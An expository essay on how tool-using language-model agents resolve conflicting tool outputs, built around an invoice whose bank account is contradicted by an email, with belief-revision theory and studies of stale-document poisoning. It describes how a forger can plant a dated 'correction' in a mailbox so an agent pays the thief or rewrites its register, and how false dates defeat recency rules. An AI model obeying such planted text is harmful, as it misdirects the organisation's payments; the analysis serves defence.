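# How language model agents should resolve conflicting outputs from the tools they call

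## What it means for tools to disagree

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and chooses its next step. A tool may be a web search, a company database, a program that runs code, or another model. Tools disagree when their reports cannot all be true, or appear to conflict, and the agent then has to decide what to believe before it acts. Before language models existed, philosophers and computer scientists spent decades studying the general problem of how to handle a report that contradicts what one already believes, and they reached several incompatible answers. The problem has become practical because agents now pay bills, change files and send mail based on what their tools return.

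### The loop and the transcript

On its own, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts this stateless engine, which maps a prompt to a response, with an agent, which places the same model inside a persistent cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

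In one pass through the loop, the model receives the whole conversation so far and writes a message to a tool, such as a request to look up a supplier. An ordinary program outside the model reads that message, runs the tool and appends the output (the tool return) to the conversation as a new message. The program then calls the model again on the longer conversation. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, this cycle repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. OpenAI adds that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

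Everything the model considers on a call must fit in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). When a long job fills the window, developers have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, or they delete old tool outputs. Anthropic regards deleting them as one of the safest ways to save space, but it is less safe if a later output contradicts a deleted one. A summary may keep an account number but drop the line that showed which tool returned it.

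Each message has a role. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models, lists five. System and developer messages set up the model and carry the application's instructions, user messages carry the request, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold what the tools return. Software joins the messages into one sequence before the model reads them. A special marker opens each message, a short header names the role, and further markers separate the header from the content and close the message. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls a weather function, and the result arrives as a message whose header names that function and whose content is one line of text saying that it is sunny and the temperature is 20. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman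 and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for modern language models generally, with every message, tool call and tool output in a single stream of tokens.

The header of a tool message identifies the tool, but not the source of what the tool returned. A mail search has the same header whether it found an email from the supplier or one from a stranger. The sender's name, if it appears at all, is part of the content, as text that somebody typed. A report's provenance is its origin and every tool or store it passed through, and the message format gives the agent only the last step.

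The format also doesn't indicate whether a return is true. Some developers fill this gap with an instruction. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a system that merges several agents' attempts at one task and whose prompt includes the rule "Tool results are ground truth; agent reasoning is not." The rule is sensible for choosing between a return and the model's own interpretation of it. But observing that a database returned a number doesn't establish that the number is correct, and when two databases return different numbers, both count as ground truth under the rule. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark for models that receive wrong tool returns, lists some ordinary ways for a tool to fail: stale data, faulty configuration, or matching a query to the wrong entity.

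### An invoice with two account numbers

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. It looks up the supplier in the company's register, which returns account 4471. It runs the invoice through a document reader, which also returns 4471. It then searches the company's mail and finds a message stating that the register is out of date and the account is 9026.

The records in this transcript could disagree for several reasons. The supplier may have changed banks, in which case 4471 was correct when it was entered and the agent should now use 9026. Or the colleague who wrote the message may have made an honest mistake and confused this supplier with another. Dates don't help with that kind of error. The agent needs to know which record-keeper makes fewer mistakes, and it has some reason to doubt other things the same colleague wrote.

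Both numbers may also be right. The supplier may take domestic payments at 4471 and foreign ones at 9026, and the sender, who deals only with the foreign branch, may have mistaken the difference for an error. In that case, the agent should keep both reports and work out which kind of payment this is.

A thief may also have written the message, in which case the agent should discard it and alert someone. Lies and honest mistakes both put false text in front of the agent, but only a liar picks the wording, date and channel to suit the rule that the agent probably follows. A rule that works well against honest mistakes may therefore work badly against lies.

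*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) classifies conflicts between search results in a similar way and gives the proper response to each type. If some pages are outdated, the model should prefer the current ones. If the pages answer different questions, it should combine the answers without presenting them as a debate. For example, a query about when Toyota "first came" brought up 1933, 1937 and 1955 because the pages concerned different events in the company's history. Conflicting opinions, which don't arise with bank details, call for a neutral summary. The model should disregard misinformation.

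Cattan and colleagues' last category, misinformation, includes both honest error and deceit. Their example is a page that says a television season was released on 30 May 2017, which looks like a slip, since the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. Of the 458 queries in their collection, 161 showed no conflict, 115 involved complementary answers, 115 conflicting opinions, 62 outdated information and only 5 misinformation. They think misinformation is scarce there because search engines demote it, and they caution that they selected the queries, so the proportions don't show how often each type occurs naturally. The proportions are a poor guide to a mailbox in any case, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

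### Memory and instructions

The invoice case sets tool returns against each other. Much of the research concerns a different clash, between a tool and the model's own memory, meaning what it learned in training. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, define it by asking the model the same question twice. If *f*(*q*) is the answer from memory alone and *f*(*q*; *T*) the answer with the tool set *T*, a conflict exists when

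*f*(*q*) ≠ *f*(*q*; *T*).

On benchmarks weighted towards mathematics and science, they found such conflicts in 14.1% of cases for GPT-4o and 83.2% for a small model built on Llama 3. Those models are now old, and the rates reflect their arithmetic more than the behaviour of current agents. *MemToC* uses a tighter design with 542 factual questions. The model first answers from memory, then gets the same question with a correct tool result, an incorrect one, an error message or no result. Memory gives the model an independent check in these tests, although earlier evaluations cited in the paper found that models overwhelmingly adopted tool outputs anyway. The model has no such check in the invoice case, because it is unlikely to have learned this supplier's current account in training, so all its evidence is in the transcript.

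Conflicts over facts also differ from conflicts over instructions, which developers already have a settled procedure for resolving. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this procedure the chain of command, in which each instruction has a level of authority and the higher level prevails. OpenAI ranks system instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, and it gives tool messages no authority. When two instructions are at the same level, the later one supersedes the earlier.

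That last rule does not carry over to facts, because a user who changes her request has changed what she wants, while someone who reports a new account number has not thereby changed the account. Ranking tool messages lowest does not help either, since the ranking only determines which instructions the agent obeys. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) summarises the intended role of tool outputs as something that "should inform but not command". The message about account 9026 contains no command, so an agent that ignored every order in its mail would still have to decide whether to believe it.

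Real conflicts can mix the two. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes factual, procedural, permission and format conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures, and a single model may follow its memory in one type of conflict and the procedures in another. When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before taking any consequential action. Whether facts from unclear sources should be treated the same way is disputed.

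### What "most recent" can mean

Advice to trust the most recent report is ambiguous. It may refer to arrival order, which is the order in which reports enter the agent's context, or to the claimed date, which is the date on the report and may have been set falsely by its author. It may also refer to a correction, which is a later report that an earlier one was wrong or is out of date. A correction can be true, mistaken or forged.

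If the message about account 9026 is dated yesterday and the register entry is a year old, all of these favour 9026. But they could easily favour different accounts. If the agent had searched the mail first and then opened the register, arrival order would favour 4471, even though nothing about the supplier or its bank would be different. Arrival order results from the agent's own choices. The agent can be certain of it, because the surrounding software appends each result as it arrives, but by itself it is weak evidence about when anything happened in the world.

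A claimed date is more informative if the author is honest. Even then, it may be the wrong date. For example, a database may stamp a record with the time of the query instead of the time a clerk last verified the entry. An author can also call a message a correction by adding one sentence, whether or not it is one.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions. In one condition, the two sources covered different periods and carried explicit timestamps, and the later period was always the right guide. The researchers independently varied which source came last in the prompt. The small open models they tested responded to both the timestamps and the order of the sources, and followed the timestamps more consistently than explicit notes about reliability.

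### Case T and case F

The change of bank and the forgery are the hardest of the possible histories to tell apart, because the agent reads the same words in both. In case T (true), the supplier has changed banks and the message is genuine. In case F (forged), the supplier has changed nothing and the message is fake.

| Order of arrival | Tool | Return | Case T | Case F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier register | Account 4471 | Out of date | Correct |
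| 2 | Invoice reader | Account 4471 | Out of date: the supplier issued the invoice before the move | Correct |
| 3 | Mail search | The register is out of date; the account is 9026 | Correct | Forged |

A policy is a rule that takes a transcript and yields an action. Because the transcripts in T and F are identical, a policy must take the same action in both, or choose each action with the same probability if it chooses at random. A policy that pays 9026 is right in T but pays the thief in F, while one that pays 4471 is right in F but in T sends the money to an account the supplier has left. Either policy looks excellent if it is tested only on the case it gets right, so a fair test has to include both cases.

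*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. It has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random cannot exceed 25%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with 28% of pairs correct on average. Yet these pairs are in one way easier than the invoice, because the agent can find the detail that should stop it, whereas it has no such detail to distinguish T from F.

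The agent can, however, get a longer transcript, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. The answer will probably differ between T and F. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false statements planted in agents' memories, makes the general point that telling a false assertion from a true one usually takes evidence from outside the text being examined.

The difficulty of case F depends on what the forger can do. We assume the forger can write text that one tool, the mail search, will return, but cannot alter the register or the agent. Edelman and colleagues assume similar access, which an attacker gets by setting up a website or sending an email. Their attackers use it to pass off text as a message from the user. The invoice forger doesn't need to do this. The forged message arrives correctly labelled as a tool return, so it would deceive even an agent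 that tracked every role perfectly.

The forger can choose the claimed date, call the message a correction and guess which policy the agent follows. The forger can also change the register indirectly, through the agent. If the agent has permission to edit the register and believes the message, it will enter 9026, and the next payment will start from a register that matches the forged message.

### Five positions

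An agent could follow the newest report and pay 9026, reasoning that when the world is changing, the latest report is the most likely to be current. It could follow the best source, ranking the register above the mailbox and paying 4471 whatever arrives later. It could record the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when those reasons fail. It could weigh each report by its source's reliability, meaning the probability that what the source reports is true, and combine the results into odds on which account is correct. Or it could seek confirmation through a channel the forger does not control and tell the user about the conflict before paying.

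## The view that the newest report should win

If two reports give different bank accounts for a supplier, an agent that follows the newest report pays the account in the newer one. The argument for this policy is that records go out of date. Suppliers change banks, courts overturn precedents and software makers remove functions, so an entry that was accurate when it was made can become wrong without anyone editing it. When two reports disagree about a single value, following the newer one gives the agent the right value if the facts have changed, and also if the older report was a mistake.

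Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 suppliers change banks in a year and announce it, and colleagues mistakenly announce a change for 2 others. An agent that believes every announcement picks the right account in 20 of the 22 conflicts with the register, while one that always keeps to the register picks it in 2. Cattan and colleagues also found far more conflicts from outdated pages than from misinformation in the search results they annotated. Their selection exaggerates the difference, though, because they took some of the queries from FreshQA, a collection of questions about fast-changing facts.

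The rule also requires little computation. An agent that keeps only the newest value of each field (last-write-wins) has to compare two positions in the transcript, or two dates. Working out how a change affects a whole body of beliefs takes far more computation. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of programs and theories for revising beliefs, that the standard revision operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case. Every known exact method for problems that hard can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

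The rule is also predictable. Anyone who reads the transcript can tell which account the agent will pay, and a supplier that changes banks knows that one notice is enough. Mistakes can be corrected quickly, because the next correct report replaces a wrong one. An agent that favours established records may keep a wrong account number for years.

### Belief sets and the Levi identity

AGM theory, the dominant logical theory of belief change, also gives priority to new information. It is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose *On the logic of theory change* (1985) set out its central constructions. The version used here is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

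In AGM theory an agent's beliefs form a belief set *K*, a set of sentences that contains all of its own logical consequences. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*A*) is the set of all logical consequences of *A*. No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi treated *K* as the sentences the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has worked them all out.

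An agent can change *K* in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing, so that *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}). Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* without adding its negation. Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes as much else as is needed for consistency.

Suppose the agent believes that the supplier takes payment at 4471 and that the supplier has only one account. Let *p* be "the supplier takes payment at 9026". If the agent simply expands by *p*, its beliefs become contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. It would then also believe that the supplier takes payment at 1234. The Levi identity avoids this by clearing a space before adding anything:

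*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

The agent first contracts by ¬*p*, the statement that the supplier does not take payment at 9026. That statement follows from the agent's two beliefs together, so the agent must give up at least one of them. If it gives up the belief that the supplier takes payment at 4471, it ends with 9026 alone. If it gives up the belief that the supplier has only one account, it ends with both numbers, which would be correct for a supplier with separate domestic and foreign accounts.

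AGM theory leaves it to a selection function to determine which belief the agent should drop. The function picks the best among the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply ¬*p*. If it picks several, the agent keeps only the beliefs common to all of them. An entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up, can serve the same purpose.

### The postulates

Whatever the selection function, AGM revision obeys a set of postulates. All but one of them concern what happens to the agent's other beliefs.

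| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The agent's new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The agent adds nothing except *p* and what follows from *p* together with its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* contradicts nothing the agent believes, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
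| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is consistent | A coherent report never leaves the agent with contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Rewording a report makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* | Learning *p* and *q* together yields nothing beyond learning *p* and then adding *q*. |
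| Subexpansion | If ¬*q* ∉ *K* ∗ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) | If *q* fits with what the agent believes after learning *p*, learning both together yields at least as much as learning *p* and then adding *q*. |

The remaining postulate is success:

*p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p*.

Under the success postulate, an agent that revises its beliefs *K* by *p* then believes *p*, so *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* for every *K*. If *p* is "the supplier takes payment at 9026", the agent accepts 9026 after one message, whether *K* rests on one register entry or on a thousand confirmed payments to 4471, and the formula has no variable for who sent the message.

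The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates. An agent that accepts a self-contradictory statement ends up believing everything. An agent may also reasonably find some coherent claims so implausible that no report would make it believe them.

The theory's origins help explain why it requires success. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, where a new provision has priority because the legislature has the power to make it law. The sender of a message has no such power over a supplier's bank account. Success is a sensible requirement when the agent has already decided to accept the input and only has to fit it in, but the agent with the invoice still has to make that decision, which is the hard part.

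AGM theory also has no explicit representation of time. The "new" sentence is whichever one the agent takes in next, so priority depends on the order of arrival, not the claimed date. The revised belief set also keeps no record of the change. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) observes that traditional AGM theory gives the agent no information about its own epistemic state, so an agent that has switched to 9026 has no belief that it used to favour 4471.

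### Revising and updating

An agent may add a belief because it has learned something new about an unchanged world, which logicians usually call "revision", or because the world has changed, which they call "updating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that the agent knows holds either a book or a magazine but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a book has since been put there, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may already have been there.

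In 1992, Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed marking the difference by attaching times to sentences. The agent believes pairs such as ⟨*p*, *t*₁⟩, meaning that *p* holds at time *t*₁. Let *t*₁ be the day the clerk entered 4471 and *t*₂ the day of the message. "The supplier has moved to 9026" adds ⟨9026, *t*₂⟩, which is compatible with ⟨4471, *t*₁⟩. It contradicts only the agent's assumption that the account has stayed the same since *t*₁. "The clerk mistyped the number, which was always 9026" adds ⟨9026, *t*₁⟩, which contradicts the register.

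The agent should make the same payment after either message, but what else it should do depends on which one it received. If the supplier has moved, last year's payments reached the right account, and the register's other entries are no less reliable than any entries of that age. If the clerk made a mistake, last year's payments may have gone to the wrong account, and the agent has a reason to check the clerk's other entries.

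In the invoice case, the message that the register is out of date describes a change in the world. Such a message is easy to believe, whether it is forged (case F) or genuine (case T), because the agent can accept it without concluding that anyone made an error.

Time indices also help the defender of recency when old information arrives last. If the agent queries the register again an hour after reading the mail, the number 4471 is the latest result, but it is still the clerk's entry from *t*₁. An agent that records the time to which each report applies will see that it has learned nothing about *t*₂. Some later reports may also reflect the agent's own actions, such as an edit it made to the register. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) develops operators for sequences in which an agent both acts on the world and observes it.

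### Querying the register again

Without time indices, the second register query is another revision, and the AGM postulates put few constraints on repeated revision. An agent starts with a belief set and a ranking that guides which beliefs it gives up. After one revision, it has a new belief set but no new ranking to guide the next revision.

Theorists of repeated revision therefore have the agent keep a ranking of possible worlds from most to least plausible. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When it revises by *p*, the most plausible worlds in which *p* holds move to the front, and the theorist has to specify how to order the rest. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four constraints on that order in 1997. Here *q* ⊢ *p* means that *q* implies *p*, and the glosses largely follow *Admissible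 and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011).

- **DP1.** If *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. A more specific report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- **DP2.** If *q* ⊢ ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*. When two reports contradict each other, the later one prevails, and the agent believes what it would have believed on the later report alone.
- **DP3.** If *K* ∗ *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* ⊢ *p*. If *q* would have led the agent to believe *p* anyway, learning *p* beforehand does not prevent it.
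- **DP4.** If *K* ∗ *q* ⊬ ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* ⊬ ¬*p*. Learning *p* never causes the agent to reject *p* later.

Under DP2, the account the agent pays depends on which tool it called last. Suppose the agent takes each report to mean "this account and no other", so that the two numbers exclude each other. It begins with 4471, accepts 9026 from the mail, and then queries the register again, which still gives 4471. By DP2, it now has the beliefs it would have had if the message had never arrived. If it searches the mail once more, it goes back to 9026.

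The outcome depends more on the revision method if each report means only "the supplier takes payment at this account", and the agent believes, but could give up believing, that exactly one of the two accounts is valid. Natural revision, which researchers usually credit to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible worlds that fit the new report to the front and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, puts every world that fits the report ahead of every world that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group. The table shows the results of both, with "<" for "more plausible than" and "=" for "as plausible as". The agent believes whatever is at the left.

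| Report | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | only 4471 = only 9026 < both = neither | only 4471 = only 9026 < both = neither |
| Register: 4471 | only 4471 < only 9026 < both = neither | only 4471 < both < only 9026 < neither |
| Mail: 9026 | only 9026 < only 4471 < both = neither | both < only 9026 < only 4471 < neither |
| Register again: 4471 | only 4471 < only 9026 < both = neither | both < only 4471 < only 9026 < neither |

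Under natural revision, the agent still switches back and forth between the accounts. Under lexicographic revision, it concludes from the message that both accounts are valid, and the second register query doesn't change this conclusion, because a register entry of 4471 is compatible with a second account also being valid. In case F, the agent would still treat the thief's account as valid.

Darwiche and Pearl defended the lexicographic kind of answer with an example in which an agent initially believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. The agent then gets persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl thought the agent should conclude that both took part. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the evidence is, which neither operator takes as an input.

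Each operator also fails in its own way. Suppose the invoice reader returns a due date of Friday between the message and the second register query. Under natural revision, the agent forgets the due date when it goes back to 4471, although the date has nothing to do with the account. Darwiche and Pearl give an example of the same form, in which an agent takes a strange animal for a bird, sees that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision, the agent no longer believes that the animal is red.

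Lexicographic revision keeps the due date but can give too much weight to a late remark. In an example from Booth and Meyer, a visitor to a wildlife park clearly sees that a distant creature is red. A bystander says that since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the bystander's rule over what the visitor saw, so the visitor concludes that the creature isn't red. Similarly, an agent might verify that an invoice is genuine and then read a message saying that genuine invoices from this supplier are payable to 9026. If the register then returns 4471, an agent using lexicographic revision concludes that the invoice is not genuine.

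Booth and Meyer trace the difference to two readings of recency. Success expresses only "most recent is best", which concerns the latest report. Lexicographic revision adds that "more recent is better", so every report outranks every earlier one. They propose restrained revision as a middle course, which changes the order as natural revision does but also breaks ties in favour of the new report. This is enough to preserve the due date and the visitor's eyesight. With the two account numbers, restrained revision still switches back and forth, as natural revision does.

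### Revising by what the tool returned

A defender of AGM theory can answer that all these examples give the agent the wrong sentence as input. When the mail search returns the message, the agent learns that the search returned a message giving the account as 9026, not that the account is 9026. If the input is what the agent learned, the success postulate does no harm, because the software that runs the loop appended the returned message, and the sentence is true in both case T and case F.

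*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) has an example that fits this reply. Sophia believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. This new information is about the forecast, not the weather, and she must give up either her belief that Wednesday will be sunny or her belief that forecasts are always reliable. In Huber's version she holds the belief about forecasts more firmly, so she gives up the one about Wednesday. If she had held the belief about Wednesday more firmly, she could have accepted the same information and still believed that Wednesday would be sunny.

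In the invoice case, the reply separates what the mail search returned from a linking belief, such as "messages in the company mail give correct bank details". The agent concludes that 9026 is correct only if it holds both. If it records only what each tool returned, its records never conflict, because the register did return 4471 and the mail search did return 9026. By vacuity, the agent then adds each new record without having to give up an earlier one.

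This is a good defence of success, but it turns the whole disagreement into one about the linking beliefs. The postulates don't determine whether the agent should give up its belief in 4471 or its trust in the mail, or whether any distrust should extend to only this message, to its sender, or to everything in the mailbox. The same difficulty arises later in Huber's story, when Tuesday turns out sunny. Either Sophia misheard the forecast or forecasts are less reliable than she thought, and AGM theory gives her no way to choose, because her first revision left her without a new ranking.

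In some later theories, the input includes some of the information needed to resolve the conflict. In two-dimensional revision, as Huber describes it, Sophia's input is that the sky is sunny, together with the comparison that she trusts her eyes at least as much as the forecast. A tool message that contains only the tool's name and some text lacks such a comparison, so someone has to supply it.

The reply also fails to preserve the policy that the newest report should win. An agent that revises its beliefs by "the mail search returned 9026" may still pay 4471, and recency then plays no part in the decision. To keep recency, a defender has to write it into the linking belief, for instance as "the report with the latest date is correct".

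### Dates and outdated documents

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested rules of this kind on retrieved documents. They collected 317 reversals of official knowledge: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal reversal, the United States Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. Each item has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The researchers count an answer as poisoned if the model was right without any document and wrong after it received the outdated one.

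With a neutrally worded prompt, an outdated document overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document where it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. An April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. In all these trials the outdated document was the last evidence to arrive, so a policy of trusting the latest arrival would have favored the wrong answer.

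A rule based on dates did far better under ideal conditions. When the current document was available and correctly dated, the rule cut poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to 0 for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to 0 for a model identified only as "Claude" in the appendix. The second model was probably Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the totals match the number of medical questions, out of 87, that each model answered correctly without documents (76% for GPT-4o and 89% for Sonnet 4.6). Newer models have since replaced both, but the result depends mainly on which document the model receives.

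Ahmed and colleagues say that the zeros are "not the realistic defense estimate". The benchmark also favours the rule by construction. Every item is a genuine reversal, so the document with the later true date is always right. All 317 items correspond to case T of the invoice, and none to case F.

Their more realistic test used a fixed formula to choose among one current and two outdated documents. It gives each document the score

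(*S* + *R*)/2 + *B*/10.

The similarity term *S* measures how closely the document matches the question in meaning. The recency term *R* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and the bonus *B* is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, the formula lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model in law and medicine. GPT-4o's rate in law, for example, fell from 70% to 61%. More than half of the answers that had been correct were still poisoned. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point drop in the rate to a 1.1-point rise.

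When the researchers gave the documents wrong dates, the formula never selected the current document in any of the four domains, and plain matching by meaning did better. A recency rule therefore depends on accurate dates, and the sender of an email can choose its stated date.

The invoice example shows how strongly the formula favours newer items. Suppose the register entry is the oldest item in the index and the message about 9026 is the newest. The message gets 0.5 for recency and 0.1 for the statement that the register is out of date, a total of 0.6. If *S* lies between 0 and 1, the register entry can make up at most 0.5 by matching the question better, so the message ranks higher however good that match is.

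Another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that the publication date is the wrong thing to look at. For each of 50 reversals, they showed models the same historical document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and superseded on the other. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With a prose statement of when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases respectively. With the same information in a small table, both switched in all 50.

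Recognising that a document might be out of date was not enough to prevent errors either. In a separate test, the small Qwen model labelled 76 of the 87 outdated medical documents "uncertain". For 49 questions, it had given the document that label, could answer correctly without the document, and was instructed to follow it. It still answered 36 of them incorrectly.

The large models made good use of explicit statements of when a claim stops being true, which are close to the time-indexed sentences that Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed. A register could store such limits, for example by recording when a clerk last confirmed an account with the supplier and when the next confirmation is due. A message can also state a limit, as in "From 1 May, use account 9026 instead of 4471", but a thief can write that message as easily as the supplier can.

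## The view that the better source should win

An agent can also settle a conflict by comparing the reports' sources, regardless of their dates or order of arrival. Many companies designate one store, called the system of record, as the authority for each kind of fact. If the supplier register is the system of record for bank details, an agent that follows the best source pays 4471 whenever the register gives 4471, whatever it finds in the mail.

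The main argument for this policy is that only a few people can change the register, and a careful company makes them check with the supplier first, while anyone who has the address can write to the mailbox. In case F, the forger chooses the wording of the message, its claimed date and the number of copies, but none of these affects the ranking, which the company fixed before the forger wrote anything. The ranking also stops the agent from switching between accounts as it repeats its queries, because a second search of the mail only produces another report of the same low rank.

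Preferring the newest report is itself a way of ranking reports. Liberatore (2014), in *Belief revision by examples*, observes that researchers on belief revision usually take the reliability of sources as given, derive it from time or assume that it is the same for all sources. Standard revision treats the new statement as more reliable than the old ones. Someone who prefers the register to the mailbox therefore accepts ranking reports and objects only to ranking them by time.

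### Entrenchment orderings

AGM theory seems to have a natural place for such a ranking in its entrenchment ordering of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Gärdenfors had explanatory power and informational value in mind, so someone who has to choose should generally give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. But as *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) points out, the definition of the ordering does not refer to any method of contraction or revision. A company can base the ordering on a ranking of sources, provided the result meets the five conditions Gärdenfors and Makinson used in 1988. Here *p* ≤ *q* means that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*, and *p* < *q* means that it is less entrenched.

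| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r* | The ranks form a consistent order. |
| Dominance | If *p* ⊢ *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | A belief is never harder to give up than something it implies, because giving up the implied statement means giving up the belief too. |
| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ (*p* & *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* & *q*) | To give up "*p* and *q*", the agent only has to give up one of them, so the pair is no easier to give up than its weaker member. |
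| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, then *p* ∉ *K* if and only if *p* ≤ *q* for all *q* | The bottom rank contains exactly the statements that the agent does not believe. |
| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for all *q*, then *p* ∈ Cn(∅) | Only logical truths have the top rank. |

Under dominance and conjunctiveness, a conjunction has exactly the same rank as its weaker member. Adding transitivity makes any two statements comparable, so a company that uses this theory must decide how a contract ranks relative to a bank statement. Almeida and Casals warn that such a complete order can misrepresent importance that depends on context, and that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the order.

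The ordering determines a contraction by the following rule:

*q* ∈ *K* ÷ *p* if and only if *q* ∈ *K* and either *p* < (*p* ∨ *q*) or *p* ∈ Cn(∅).

The last clause covers logical truths, which the agent cannot give up, so trying to remove one changes nothing. If *p* turned out to be false, "*p* or *q*" would leave *q* as the only possibility, so the comparison with "*p* or *q*" in effect tests whether the agent would still hold *q* once it doubted *p*. A simpler rule, called severe withdrawal, keeps *q* only if *p* < *q*. It makes the agent discard unrelated beliefs that rank no higher than *p*, so doubting an account number could make it lose its belief about an invoice's due date.

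### The invoice with the register on top

Let *a* be "the supplier takes payment at 4471", which comes from the register, and let *b* be "the supplier takes payment at 9026". Let *s* be the assumption that the supplier does not use both numbers. The agent believes *a* and *s*, but it is more confident that the supplier uses at least one of the two numbers than it is of either *a* or *s*. It ranks *s* below *a* because *s* is only an assumption.

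Suppose first that the message says only that the supplier takes payment at 9026. To accept *b*, the agent has to contract by ¬*b*, which is equivalent to the conjunction of *s* and "*a* or ¬*b*". By dominance, "*a* or ¬*b*" ranks at least as high as *a*, and therefore above *s*. The weaker member of the conjunction is *s*, so ¬*b* has the same rank as *s*. The agent keeps *a*, because "¬*b* or *a*" ranks above ¬*b*. It gives up *s*, because "¬*b* or *s*" is equivalent to *s* and ranks no higher than ¬*b*. It then adds *b*. Other rankings lead to other results:

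| Ranking | What the agent gives up | Accounts it then considers valid |
|---|---|---|
| Register above the one-account assumption | The assumption | 4471 and 9026 |
| One-account assumption above the register | 4471 | 9026 only |
| Both equal | Both | 9026, and perhaps 4471 |

The agent accepts 9026 in every row. The actual message is worse because it also states that the register is out of date. Its content is "¬*a* and *b*", so the agent has to contract by its negation, "*a* or ¬*b*". The register's entry implies "*a* or ¬*b*", so the agent has to give up the entry, however high it ranks. The agent then believes only 9026 and, in case F, pays the thief even though it still ranks the register highest.

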